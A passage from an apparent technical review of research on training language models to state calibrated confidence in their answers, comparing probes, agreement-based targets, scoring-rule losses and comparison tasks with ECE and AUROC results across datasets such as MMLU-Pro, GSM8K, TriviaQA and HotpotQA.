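The result shows that LoRA with a query learns something beyond question difficulty. It also suggests that difficulty accounts for a good part of the AUROC, and perhaps for everything a probe detects. The exact share is uncertain because swapping hides the answer but also trains the model to reply "yes" to answers it may well recognize as wrong. This could interfere with learning in ways that leaving the answer out would not.

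Xiao and colleagues trained predictors on MMLU that saw the question alone, the question with the chosen option, or the question with the model's full written response. For predictors trained on a single model's answers, adding the chosen option made them about 4 percentage points more accurate at judging whether the answer was right. Adding the full response improved accuracy again, so the way a model words and explains its answer also helps predict whether it is right. Predictors that saw only the question still did clearly better than chance. Both experiments therefore suggest that predictors use a mixture of topic difficulty and judgment of the answer.

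Kapoor and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the tuned model's confidence and the length of its answers across MMLU subjects, so they could largely dismiss length as one possible shortcut.

### Whether a model judges its own answers best

To test whether a model is best at predicting which of its own answers are right, Kapoor and colleagues trained models to predict whether another model's answers were right. Mistral 7B had a higher AUROC on LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B had on its own. Several earlier researchers had argued that a model carries an internal signal of truth. If that signal were available only to the model that wrote the answers, that model should have made the best predictions.

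This shows that good confidence does not require access to the state of the model that produced the answer, though such access could still help a little. Mistral 7B is the stronger model, so it will sometimes detect wrong answers that LLaMA-2 7B misses, and that advantage could outweigh any benefit LLaMA-2 7B gets from access to its own state. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes a similar objection to comparisons between different models, and argues that a fair test needs a second model with nearly the same knowledge.

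Xiao and colleagues ran into the same problem with larger models. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at judging both models' MMLU answers, but it also answered more of the questions correctly (83.5% against 78.3%). When the researchers hid the answers, so that Qwen could no longer use what it had learned to check them, the two models were about equally good at predicting whether Llama would get a question right. Llama's predictions were accurate 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

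These two figures only weakly support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that models have little privileged knowledge of their own correctness. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been as accurate as either model. When neither model beats a constant guess, comparing their accuracy can't reveal a small difference in self-knowledge.

The comparison by Kadavath and colleagues is closer to a fair test because their two models differed only in pretraining data. Starting the classifier from the model whose success it had to predict, rather than from the other model, raised the AUROC by at most 0.026. This suggests that a private signal may exist but adds little on questions like these. Later researchers tested this more directly by changing what a single model knows and checking whether its confidence followed.

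### Sentence embeddings and predictors for many models

On open-ended MMLU, sentence embeddings from SBERT, a small open model, and from OpenAI did about as well as the probe. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) distinguishes question-side information from model-side information. Question-side information, such as the subject or type of question, is the same for every model, while model-side information, such as whether the model has the knowledge an answer needs, varies between models. A probe's input contains both, but embeddings of the text alone did about as well, so the probe's success on this task is not evidence that it uses model-side information.

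That conclusion applies only to this probe and this task. LoRA with a query did much better than the embeddings, so it must use information they lack, whether about the right answer or about the model's own uncertainty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that probes can beat embeddings on questions about cities.

If little of the useful information is private to each model, one predictor can serve many models, including commercial ones whose weights are not public. Kapoor and colleagues suggested this, and Xiao and colleagues built such a predictor by training Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. They compared it with predictors of the same size trained only on the target model's answers.

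| Model whose MMLU answers were judged | AUROC: trained on that model only | AUROC: trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The shared predictor did at least as well as the separate ones every time, even on the two models whose answers were not in its training set. Part of its advantage may come from having more data, since Xiao and colleagues trained it on eight times as many graded answers as each of the eight separate predictors.

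Its ECE was 0.017 and 0.029 on the two unseen models without recalibration, far below its 0.105 on TriviaQA. Calibration held up much better when the answering model changed than when the questions did. A limited grading budget therefore seems better spent on questions from the task at hand than on answers from the particular model in use.

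## From general knowledge, mathematics and trivia to law and medicine

Kapoor and colleagues used one set of weights to answer and another to judge, and Xiao and colleagues trained a separate model as the judge. A chatbot's user would rather get the answer and a reliable confidence score in the same reply. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write both. The training questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options. The researchers then tested the models on three held-out datasets covering medicine, law and common misconceptions.

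### Turning agreement into a target

For each training question, Steyvers and colleagues sampled ten answers and took the most common one. Its share of the ten is the agreement rate, s. They then graded the most common answers and calculated a(s), the accuracy of all the answers in the dataset that had agreement rate s. The target confidence is

target = a(s) + noise

where the noise is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05.

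In their example, when eight of the ten samples agree on an answer to an MMLU-Pro question, that answer might be right only 35% of the time. If the most common answer is E, the model trains on a reply such as "The answer is E and my confidence score is 0.37", which includes a little random noise added to the 0.35. The noise discourages the model from writing only the few values that a(s) can take, a habit that Lin and colleagues had seen in GPT-3.

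Sampling gives the agreement rate without labels, but a(s) requires graded answers. The difference matters because a model can repeat an answer far more often than it is right. On the MMLU-Pro test questions, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement rate had an ECE of 0.32, and a model that learned to state that rate exactly would have the same error. After training with a(s) as the target, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.05.

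All questions with the same agreement rate share a target, so these targets are finer than Lin and colleagues' (one per question type) but coarser than Kadavath and colleagues' (one per question). If all ten samples agree on a right answer to one question and on a wrong answer to another, the model learns to state the same confidence for both. It learns only how often such answers are right on average.

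Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, used a similar method on smaller models. They sampled 100 answers per question, used a curve fitted on graded answers to convert agreement among the answers to accuracy, and trained the model to write one of five phrases from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". For Llama-3.2-3B on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the AUROC was 0.784 with the conversion and 0.680 without it.

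The conversion probably improved discrimination because the models express confidence in only five phrases. A rising curve can't reverse the order of two answers, but it can give them different phrases. Each phrase covers a fifth of the range from 0 to 1, so without the conversion, agreement rates of 0.85 and 1 both become "very high confidence". If the conversion lowers them to 0.5 and 0.7, they get different phrases. Hager and colleagues found no benefit for two models whose agreement was already well calibrated. For a third, which had already trained on the questions used to fit the curve, the conversion slightly lowered the AUROC.

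Some researchers deliberately train without grading answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to add phrases such as "it is likely" according to how well an answer agreed with the model's other answers to the same question. On their measure of how closely the wording follows this agreement, where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rose from 0.52 to 0.78. The score was almost as high on two question sets not used in training. By this standard, though, a model that always gives the same wrong answer should call it certain. Users can judge from the wording how consistently the model gives an answer, but grading is needed to find out how often consistent answers are right.

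### Results on new questions from the training datasets

Steyvers and colleagues first trained a separate copy of each model on each dataset and tested it on new questions from the same dataset. The last column gives the AUROC of the ten-sample agreement rate.

| Model and dataset | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
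| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU-Pro | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GSM8K | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TriviaQA | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

In most rows, the tuned models' confidence separated correct from incorrect answers nearly as well as agreement among ten samples did, even though the tuned models wrote only one reply per question. Tuning can therefore replace most of the repeated sampling once the model is in use. The exception is Llama on TriviaQA, where training barely changed the AUROC.

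Steyvers and colleagues also measured how much of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness the stated confidence removes. Let Z be whether the answer is right, B the group of similar confidence values that the answer falls in, and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The share removed is

(H(Z) − H(Z|B)) / H(Z)

For GPT-4.1-mini, this share rose from 0 to 0.08 on MMLU-Pro, from 0 to 0.16 on GSM8K and from 0.05 to 0.27 on TriviaQA. Even after tuning, the confidence removes less than half of the uncertainty.

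Since the model trains on whole replies, tuning could also have changed its answers. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy changed by at most three percentage points in these tests. Llama's rose from 38% to 45% on MMLU-Pro, possibly because the training replies contained its most common answer out of ten samples, which is right more often than a single sample.

### Why the starting error was so large

An ECE of 0.75 on grade-school mathematics looks shocking for a 2025 model. Two choices in the study's methods account for much of it.

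The first is the answer format. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps of arithmetic, but Steyvers and colleagues required the model to reply with just an integer and a confidence score, so it could not write out the steps. In this format, GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was correct for only 46% of the problems in the full dataset.

The second is the selection of questions. All ten samples agreed on a large share of the questions, which left few examples of low agreement to learn from. To even this out, Steyvers and colleagues discarded many of the questions with perfect agreement, which the model usually got right, from both the training and the test data. The table shows how this changed the accuracy of the most common answers.

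| Dataset | GPT-4.1-mini: all questions | GPT-4.1-mini: test set | Llama-3.1-70B: all questions | Llama-3.1-70B: test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 54% | 31% | 51% | 45% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 23% | 35% | 32% |
| TriviaQA | 84% | 56% | 88% | 72% |

The untrained models' confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the dataset. As in the code test, accuracy plus ECE gives the highest possible mean confidence. For GPT-4.1-mini, this sum is between 0.90 and 0.96 on all six datasets in the study, although its accuracy ranges from 21% to 81%. For Llama, it is between 0.88 and 0.95. This fits the calibration plots, in which most of the untrained models' confidence values were 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95. The starting ECE therefore mostly reflects how hard the questions were, because the models' confidence was about 90% regardless of the question.

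If GPT-4.1-mini had stated the same average confidence on the full datasets, its ECE before fine-tuning would have been roughly 0.50 on GSM8K, 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.06 on TriviaQA. The improvement on mathematics and exam questions would still be large. But the model may not have been very overconfident on ordinary trivia questions before fine-tuning, and tuning it on the harder selection could make it underconfident there because of the base-rate shift described in the previous section.

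### Medicine, law and common misconceptions

For the main test of carry-over, Steyvers and colleagues trained each model on all three datasets together. They tested it on

- MetaMedQA: 1,373 clinical questions whose options include "none of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer", which is the right choice for some questions about made-up conditions
- LegalBench: 649 questions from 25 legal tasks, such as deciding whether a cited case supports a statement
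- TruthfulQA: 790 questions with two options, one true and one a popular false belief

They did not apply the selection by agreement rate to MetaMedQA or TruthfulQA, where they used every question.

| Model and test set | Accuracy before | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MetaMedQA | 69% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, LegalBench | 58% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
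| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 81% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MetaMedQA | 62% | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LegalBench | 56% | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TruthfulQA | 80% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

AUROC rose in all six rows, though GPT-4.1-mini's gain on LegalBench was not statistically significant. Calibration improved on medicine and law, much more for Llama than for GPT-4.1-mini, but got worse on TruthfulQA for both models.

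MMLU-Pro has law and health among its 14 fields, so law and medicine were not entirely new subjects, but the style of question and the set of options changed. The results are good evidence that confidence training carries over to an unfamiliar dataset, and weaker evidence that it does so to an unfamiliar subject.

TruthfulQA had a low starting ECE only because the models' usual confidence of about 90% happened to be close to their accuracy of about 80%. Tuning then trained GPT-4.1-mini to report confidence that fits an accuracy of about a third, judging by the accuracies on the selected questions. If this carried over to TruthfulQA, its confidence would be too low there. Llama's result suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, because its ECE on TruthfulQA was also 0.18 even though its training questions were easier for it.

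The number of options could be another cause. A guess is right half the time on TruthfulQA but only a tenth of the time on a ten-option MMLU-Pro question, so the same level of doubt may accompany answers that are probably wrong on MMLU-Pro but probably right on TruthfulQA. Both explanations predict underconfidence. But TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit popular false beliefs, and a model that holds one will repeat it consistently, which would make a model trained on agreement overconfident. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so we can't tell from the scores alone which effect was larger.

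### Agreement as the signal that carries over

The relationship between agreement and accuracy varies greatly between datasets. On the full datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement rate had an ECE of 0.29 on MMLU-Pro and 0.08 on TriviaQA. On a new dataset, a tuned model may still be able to estimate how stable its answer is, but the question contains no information about how often stable answers are right on that dataset. That would explain why discrimination carried over more reliably than calibration.

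Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, give evidence that models fall back on consistency when the questions are unfamiliar. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice science, medical and arithmetic questions before answering. Unlike Steyvers and colleagues, they gave each question its own target, the probability the model assigned to the correct option. They then compared the learned confidence with this measure of accuracy and with the model's consistency, which is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly.

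When Qwen3.5-9B was tested on medical topics held out of its training, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Training on arithmetic reversed the pattern, with correlations of 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy. The arithmetic test questions were close to the training ones because their difficulty lay between levels the model had seen. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medical questions, their confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the model's confidence was to its consistency.

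A model that bases its confidence on how consistently it answers can't detect the errors it makes every time. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Yax and colleagues trained it on its true accuracy on each question, so it could have learned to recognize such errors if they had something in common across topics, but evidently they had little in common. The averaged targets that Steyvers and colleagues used may therefore lose useful detail near the training data but not much on new tasks.

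The comparison covers so few datasets that the effects of question type and distance from the training data are hard to separate. Most of the contrast is between factual questions and arithmetic, where difficulty is easier to predict because it depends on the size of the numbers.

### One training dataset or three

Steyvers and colleagues write that carry-over is less consistent after training on one dataset than after training on three. The evidence they cite comes from a second task, in which the model is given two questions and chooses the one it is more confident of answering correctly. They trained separate copies of the models for this task. The supplementary tables give results on both tasks for GPT-4.1-mini trained on one dataset and tested on another. The score on the second task is the share of pairs in which the model chose the question with the higher agreement rate.

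| Trained on | Tested on | Rating: ECE | Rating: AUROC | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 to 0.08 | 0.52 to 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 to 0.20 | 0.53 to 0.55 | 0.57 to 0.59 |
| MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | 0.75 to 0.16 | 0.53 to 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.62 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.75 to 0.38 | 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.41 to 0.04 | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.67 |
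| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.41 to 0.10 | 0.75 to 0.71 | 0.68 to 0.65 |

The claim holds for comparisons. Training on one dataset left the score on the others almost unchanged on average, while training on all three raised it by 0.07 on the medicine, law and misconception questions. Llama's results were similar, with average gains of under 0.01 from one dataset and 0.13 from three.

For ratings, by contrast, training on a single dataset lowered GPT-4.1-mini's ECE in every case and raised its AUROC in five of six. The average AUROC gain was 0.05, the same as the three-dataset model's average gain on its held-out questions. Llama's AUROC gain was slightly larger with three datasets (0.07) than with one (0.04).

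Even the result for comparisons doesn't isolate the benefit of variety. The one-dataset and three-dataset models were tested on different questions, and the three-dataset models had more training examples. The held-out tests are also multiple-choice, like MMLU-Pro, whereas most of the one-dataset tests use a different answer format from the training data. A model trained on MMLU-Pro alone might have done just as well on law and medicine. The four-task experiment by Kadavath and colleagues also leaves it unclear whether variety helped.

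Training on a single dataset can also make the answers less accurate. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6% after it was trained on trivia alone. This low accuracy also helps explain why its ECE was still 0.38 after training, which is another case of base-rate shift.

### Rating one answer and choosing between two questions

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) introduced the comparison task in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*. They suspected that it would be easier for a model to pick which of two questions it is more confident about than to decide between 85% and 90%. They had five large models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, compare each question with many others, then turned the choices into confidence scores using methods for ranking chess players. Without any training, this separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than asking the model to state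 its confidence as a number. The accuracy of the answers a user would keep, averaged over all possible confidence cutoffs, was 3.5 percentage points higher.

If both tasks draw on the same internal sense of confidence, training on one should improve the other. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by training models to rate answers, to compare questions, or to do both. Each comparison example paired two questions with different agreement rates, and the target was the question with the higher rate, so comparison training needed no graded answers. The table gives averages over the three held-out datasets, using AUROC for ratings and the score defined above for comparisons.

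| Training | GPT-4.1-mini: rating | GPT-4.1-mini: comparing | Llama-3.1-70B: rating | Llama-3.1-70B: comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Ratings only | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Comparisons only | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Training on one task did not help with the other in either model. Steyvers and colleagues also looked only at pairs in which the model answered exactly one question correctly, and scored whether it had chosen that question beforehand. On this measure, training on ratings raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on medical questions from 0.66 to 0.74, but there was no consistent gain across datasets or models.

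Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn rating and comparing as separate routines. The order of the reply could also explain the result. In the rating task, the model writes its answer before its confidence, so it can learn to judge an answer it has already written. In the comparison task, it chooses between the questions before answering either one. Skill at judging finished answers would help little there, even if both tasks relied on the same underlying signal.

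The untrained scores on GSM8K suggest that the model already had such a signal. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, but when it compared two problems, 75% of the time it chose the one it would get right. Training on ratings raised their AUROC to 0.76, while training on comparisons left the comparison score about the same. The pairs were a little easier than random ones because the two questions always differed in agreement rate. Still, on these problems, rating training may have done little more than make the ratings about as informative as the comparisons already were.

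Training on both tasks gave the best average AUROC for held-out ratings in both models, and calibration improved too. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on LegalBench fell from 0.20 with ratings alone to 0.15, and Llama's fell from 0.08 to 0.03. TruthfulQA was again an exception for Llama, with AUROC dropping to 0.63, below the untrained model's 0.66.

GPT-4.1-mini did better on comparisons after training on both tasks than after training on comparisons alone. Llama did worse, though still much better than without training. Models trained on both tasks also saw roughly twice as many examples, so some of the gain in ratings could come from the extra data. Training a model on the same number of examples from one task would have shown how much.

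Another experiment did find carry-over between two ways of expressing confidence. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only to decide whether to answer a question or delegate it. Afterwards, the confidence it stated in a separate task matched its uncertainty over the answer options more closely, although the training had included no confidence numbers. What the model learns may transfer more easily between these tasks than to a choice between two questions, because both tasks concern one question at a time. A closer match to the model's own uncertainty does not necessarily make its stated confidence a better guide to which answers are right.

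## Training the written number directly with a scoring rule

Lin and colleagues got a target percentage by averaging right-or-wrong labels within each question type, and Steyvers and colleagues averaged them over answers with the same agreement rate. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues did no averaging and trained the model's written number directly, using one right-or-wrong label per answer.

Ordinary fine-tuning can't train the written number well. Suppose a model gets 70% of a group of answers right but can't tell which ones. If the training text ends in "100%" after each right answer and "0%" after each wrong one, the usual next-token loss teaches the model to give "100%" a probability of 0.7 and "0%" a probability of 0.3. A model that always writes its most probable token would then state 100% every time, and the reader would never see the 70%.

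### Squared error weighted by token probability

Li, Wu and colleagues keep the labels and change the loss. At the point where the model is about to write its confidence, they take the logits of the allowed numbers, 0 to N, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. A softmax turns these logits into probabilities q₀, …, q_N that sum to 1. Number i stands for a confidence of i/N, and the label y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is

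ℓ(q, y) = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

Each term is the squared error the model would make by writing number i, weighted by the chance that it writes that number. Suppose the only choices are 0%, 50% and 100%, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.75. If it is right, the loss is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.15.

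For a group of answers that are right 70% of the time, the expected errors are:

| Written confidence | Squared error if right | Squared error if wrong | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The expected loss is a weighted average of the last column, so it can't be lower than the smallest entry. The model reaches that minimum by putting all its probability on 50%, the allowed value nearest to its accuracy of 70%. At any accuracy, the nearest allowed value gives the lowest loss, because expected squared error grows with the distance between stated confidence and accuracy. The loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, up to rounding. The rounding error is at most half a percentage point with 101 allowed values and 5.6 points with ten.

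Splitting probability between two numbers gives a higher expected loss than always writing their average. For answers that are right 70% of the time, a model that writes 50% with probability 0.6 and 100% with probability 0.4 writes 70% on average, but its expected loss is 0.27, higher even than the 0.25 for always writing 50%. The expected loss equals the Brier score of the model's average number plus the variance of the numbers it might write, so training favors settling on one number. That suits a chatbot, whose user sees only one number.

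### Trained on one dataset, tested on five

Li, Wu and colleagues trained the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about facts in Wikipedia that typically take more than one step of reasoning to answer. Each model answered each question once, in a sentence or two, and GPT-4o graded the answers. LoRA training took about four minutes on four GPUs.

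They compared the trained models with the untrained models, with an average over three prompted replies, and with two earlier training methods, SaySelf and LACIE. SaySelf trains on confidence derived from agreement among sampled answers. LACIE trains a model to prefer confident right answers and unconfident wrong ones, with another model judging which answers sound confident.

The table gives ECE and AUROC before and after training. Only HotpotQA supplied training questions.

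| Test set | Llama ECE | Qwen ECE | Ministral ECE | Llama AUROC | Qwen AUROC | Ministral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.48 to 0.04 | 0.63 to 0.42 | 0.68 to 0.10 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.69 to 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.79 |
| GSM8K (math) | 0.19 to 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.13 | 0.29 to 0.21 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.67 |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 to 0.04 | 0.43 to 0.35 | 0.37 to 0.17 | 0.60 to 0.68 | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.51 to 0.74 |
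| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 0.15 to 0.14 | 0.22 to 0.18 | 0.28 to 0.18 | 0.62 to 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.38 to 0.20 | 0.48 to 0.35 | 0.57 to 0.27 | 0.54 to 0.57 | 0.65 to 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

No score got worse, though a few barely moved. The trained models had the best ECE of all the methods in 13 of the 15 cases, and the best AUROC in 13. One exception was Ministral on StrategyQA, where AUROC was near chance after training, while averaging over three replies gave 0.62.

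Llama's results on HotpotQA and TriviaQA are especially encouraging because its confidence rose with its accuracy. After training, it got 33% of the HotpotQA questions right and 72% of the TriviaQA ones, with an ECE of 0.04 on both. Its mean confidence must therefore have been at most 37% on HotpotQA and at least 68% on TriviaQA. Although it had trained only on questions it mostly got wrong, its confidence was at least 30 points higher on the easier dataset. The models that Kapoor and colleagues tested on code did not adjust in this way. However, HotpotQA and TriviaQA both consist of factual questions, and Llama's calibration was clearly worse on the other three datasets.

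Qwen remained badly miscalibrated even on the questions it had trained for. The form of the loss may be partly to blame. Its gradient with respect to the logit of number i is

qᵢ [(y − i/N)² − ℓ]

so a number the model almost never writes gets almost no push in either direction. A model that starts out writing 90% or 100% nearly every time will be slow to learn to write 30%. Li, Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for Ministral, which also started out very overconfident and improved much more.

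The results in the HotpotQA column may also be slightly too favorable. For Llama, Li, Wu and colleagues added the standard fine-tuning loss on the text, because without it the model sometimes omitted its confidence or repeated itself. They didn't add this loss for the other two models. For all three models, the version they chose had the lower ECE on the HotpotQA test questions. For Ministral, adding the loss would have given an ECE of 0.18 instead of 0.10.

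### Does the training data need variety?

Every training question came from one dataset, so the training data had no variety in the sense used in calibration tuning. AUROC on the four unseen datasets still rose by an average of 0.09 for Llama, 0.08 for Qwen and 0.13 for Ministral, so variety is evidently not necessary for confidence training to carry over. These gains are as large as those Steyvers and colleagues got on held-out questions after training on three datasets, although the models and tests differ.

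The choice of training dataset matters, however. Li, Wu and colleagues also trained Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA. This lowered the ECE on all five test sets but did not improve discrimination on factual questions. AUROC stayed at 0.60 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.69 to 0.66 on HotpotQA. Training on HotpotQA transferred well to GSM8K, giving an AUROC of 0.70, the same as training on GSM8K itself.

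A mixture of datasets could therefore still help someone who doesn't know which single dataset will carry over to their task. Testing whether the mixture has any other benefit would require training a third model on 1,000 questions from each of the two datasets.

On TruthfulQA, the effect of training depended on how well calibrated the models were to begin with. Steyvers and colleagues' models started with a low ECE, and their calibration got worse. Li, Wu and colleagues found that calibration improved for every model, but their models wrote their own answers, which were right only about 40% of the time, so almost any training that lowered confidence would have helped.

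### What training added

Much of the trained model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones was already present before training. Li, Wu and colleagues also asked the untrained Llama whether its answer was correct and took the probability of the "true" token as its confidence. On the four unseen datasets, this probability had an average AUROC of 0.658, the same as the trained model's written numbers, and on TriviaQA its AUROC was higher (0.77 against 0.68). But its average ECE was far worse, at 0.30 against 0.13.

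But nobody had corrected the token probabilities with labels, whereas Kapoor and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their untrained baselines. A fairer test would fit a simple correction to the token probabilities using the same 2,000 graded answers. For Llama, the clearest benefit of the training is that the model writes a usable number in its reply, which users can read without access to token probabilities.

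That number seems to depend largely on the question. When Li, Wu and colleagues had the trained Llama state its confidence before answering, its AUROC fell only from 0.74 to 0.73 on HotpotQA, and from 0.67 to 0.64 on average over the five datasets. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe on the reasoning model Qwen3-14B mostly detected which questions the model knew the answer to. When the probe was tested on right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the question's difficulty couldn't help, its AUROC was only 0.65. Its AUROC over all answers was higher on each of four sets of factual questions, including TriviaQA.

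Although the models trained only on numbers, the training did carry over to confidence expressed in words. When they wrote "low", "medium" or "high", their average AUROC over the five datasets rose from 0.57 to 0.65 for Llama, from 0.55 to 0.63 for Qwen and from 0.52 to 0.66 for Ministral. Llama's free-form hedges, such as "I'm fairly certain", also improved, with average AUROC rising from 0.62 to 0.68 when GPT-4o converted them to percentages. Steyvers and colleagues found no carry-over between rating an answer and choosing between two questions, but numbers and words are two ways of doing the same task.

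### Building a target from many samples

Uncertainty Distillation, by Hager and colleagues, instead turns agreement among 100 sampled answers into one of five confidence phrases before training. It maps agreement to accuracy with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. Fitting the curve requires questions with known answers that the model has not trained on. The model then trains on complete replies, each with an answer and its confidence phrase.

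Hager and colleagues applied this separately to MMLU and SocialIQA with Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B. AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 when they prompted the untrained models for their confidence. Sampling 20 answers and grouping them by meaning gave 0.60 to 0.67, but this method needs 20 samples for every new question. They report no ECE because the five phrases have no obvious numerical values.

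The methods differ most in how many answers they need for training. The figures for LACIE and SaySelf are from Li, Wu and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Training questions | Answers per question | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ConfTuner* | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| LACIE | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Hager and colleagues | 20,000 per dataset | 100 | 2,000,000 per dataset |
| SaySelf | 90,000 | 100 | 9,000,000 |

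Each method may need less data than it used. Li, Wu and colleagues varied the amount only for their own method, from 500 to 10,000 questions, and found little benefit beyond 2,000.

Sampling many answers to each question can be useful because it gives a better estimate of how likely the model is to be right. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, a single label is always 0.5 away from the true probability, while the average of ten labels has a standard error of 0.16. Once a question has a reference answer, a program can often grade more samples with little extra work. Someone with only a few hundred reference answers but plenty of computing power might therefore do better to sample each question repeatedly.

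Some evidence suggests that training on agreement helps when correctness labels are scarce. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares training on correctness labels alone with training on agreement first and correctness labels afterwards. Both gave similarly low ECE in most cases, but with few labels, training on correctness alone gave worse AUROC, apparently because the model had learned little more than its average accuracy.

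Training on a more accurate target also doesn't always produce better calibration. Xi and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B to write either its measured accuracy on each question or the score from their probe. Measured accuracy was the better estimate of how often the model was right, but training on it produced a less well calibrated model. They argue that measured accuracy varies in ways the model's activations don't reflect, so the model can only memorize that variation. The model trained on probe scores was trained only on TriviaQA questions, and its ECE on other factual datasets was 0.113, against 0.542 for the original reasoning model. This is another case where training on a single dataset generalized well, though only to similar questions.

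Transfer to unseen tasks is also the largest gap in the evidence for Uncertainty Distillation. Hager and colleagues trained and tested on the same datasets and left unseen tasks to future work, so their AUROCs can be compared only with Li, Wu and colleagues' results on HotpotQA.

Training on complete replies can also lower accuracy, because a reply that pairs a wrong answer with "very low confidence" teaches the model to write the wrong answer. For a small model based on T5, adding up to three wrong answers per question to the training data raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but cut accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. Li, Wu and colleagues' loss avoids this problem by covering only the confidence number, but training with it can still change accuracy. Ministral's accuracy fell by 6 points on StrategyQA and rose by 5 on TruthfulQA.

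### Confidence labels that changed the reasoning

In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) show how large such side effects can be. They had Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B solve GSM8K problems step by step, ten times per problem, and used the share of correct solutions as the target confidence. They then trained the models to write this number after a solution. The loss covered only the confidence, with no penalty for changing the rest of the text. They trained on about 750 problems and used another 1,490 to choose the best checkpoint.

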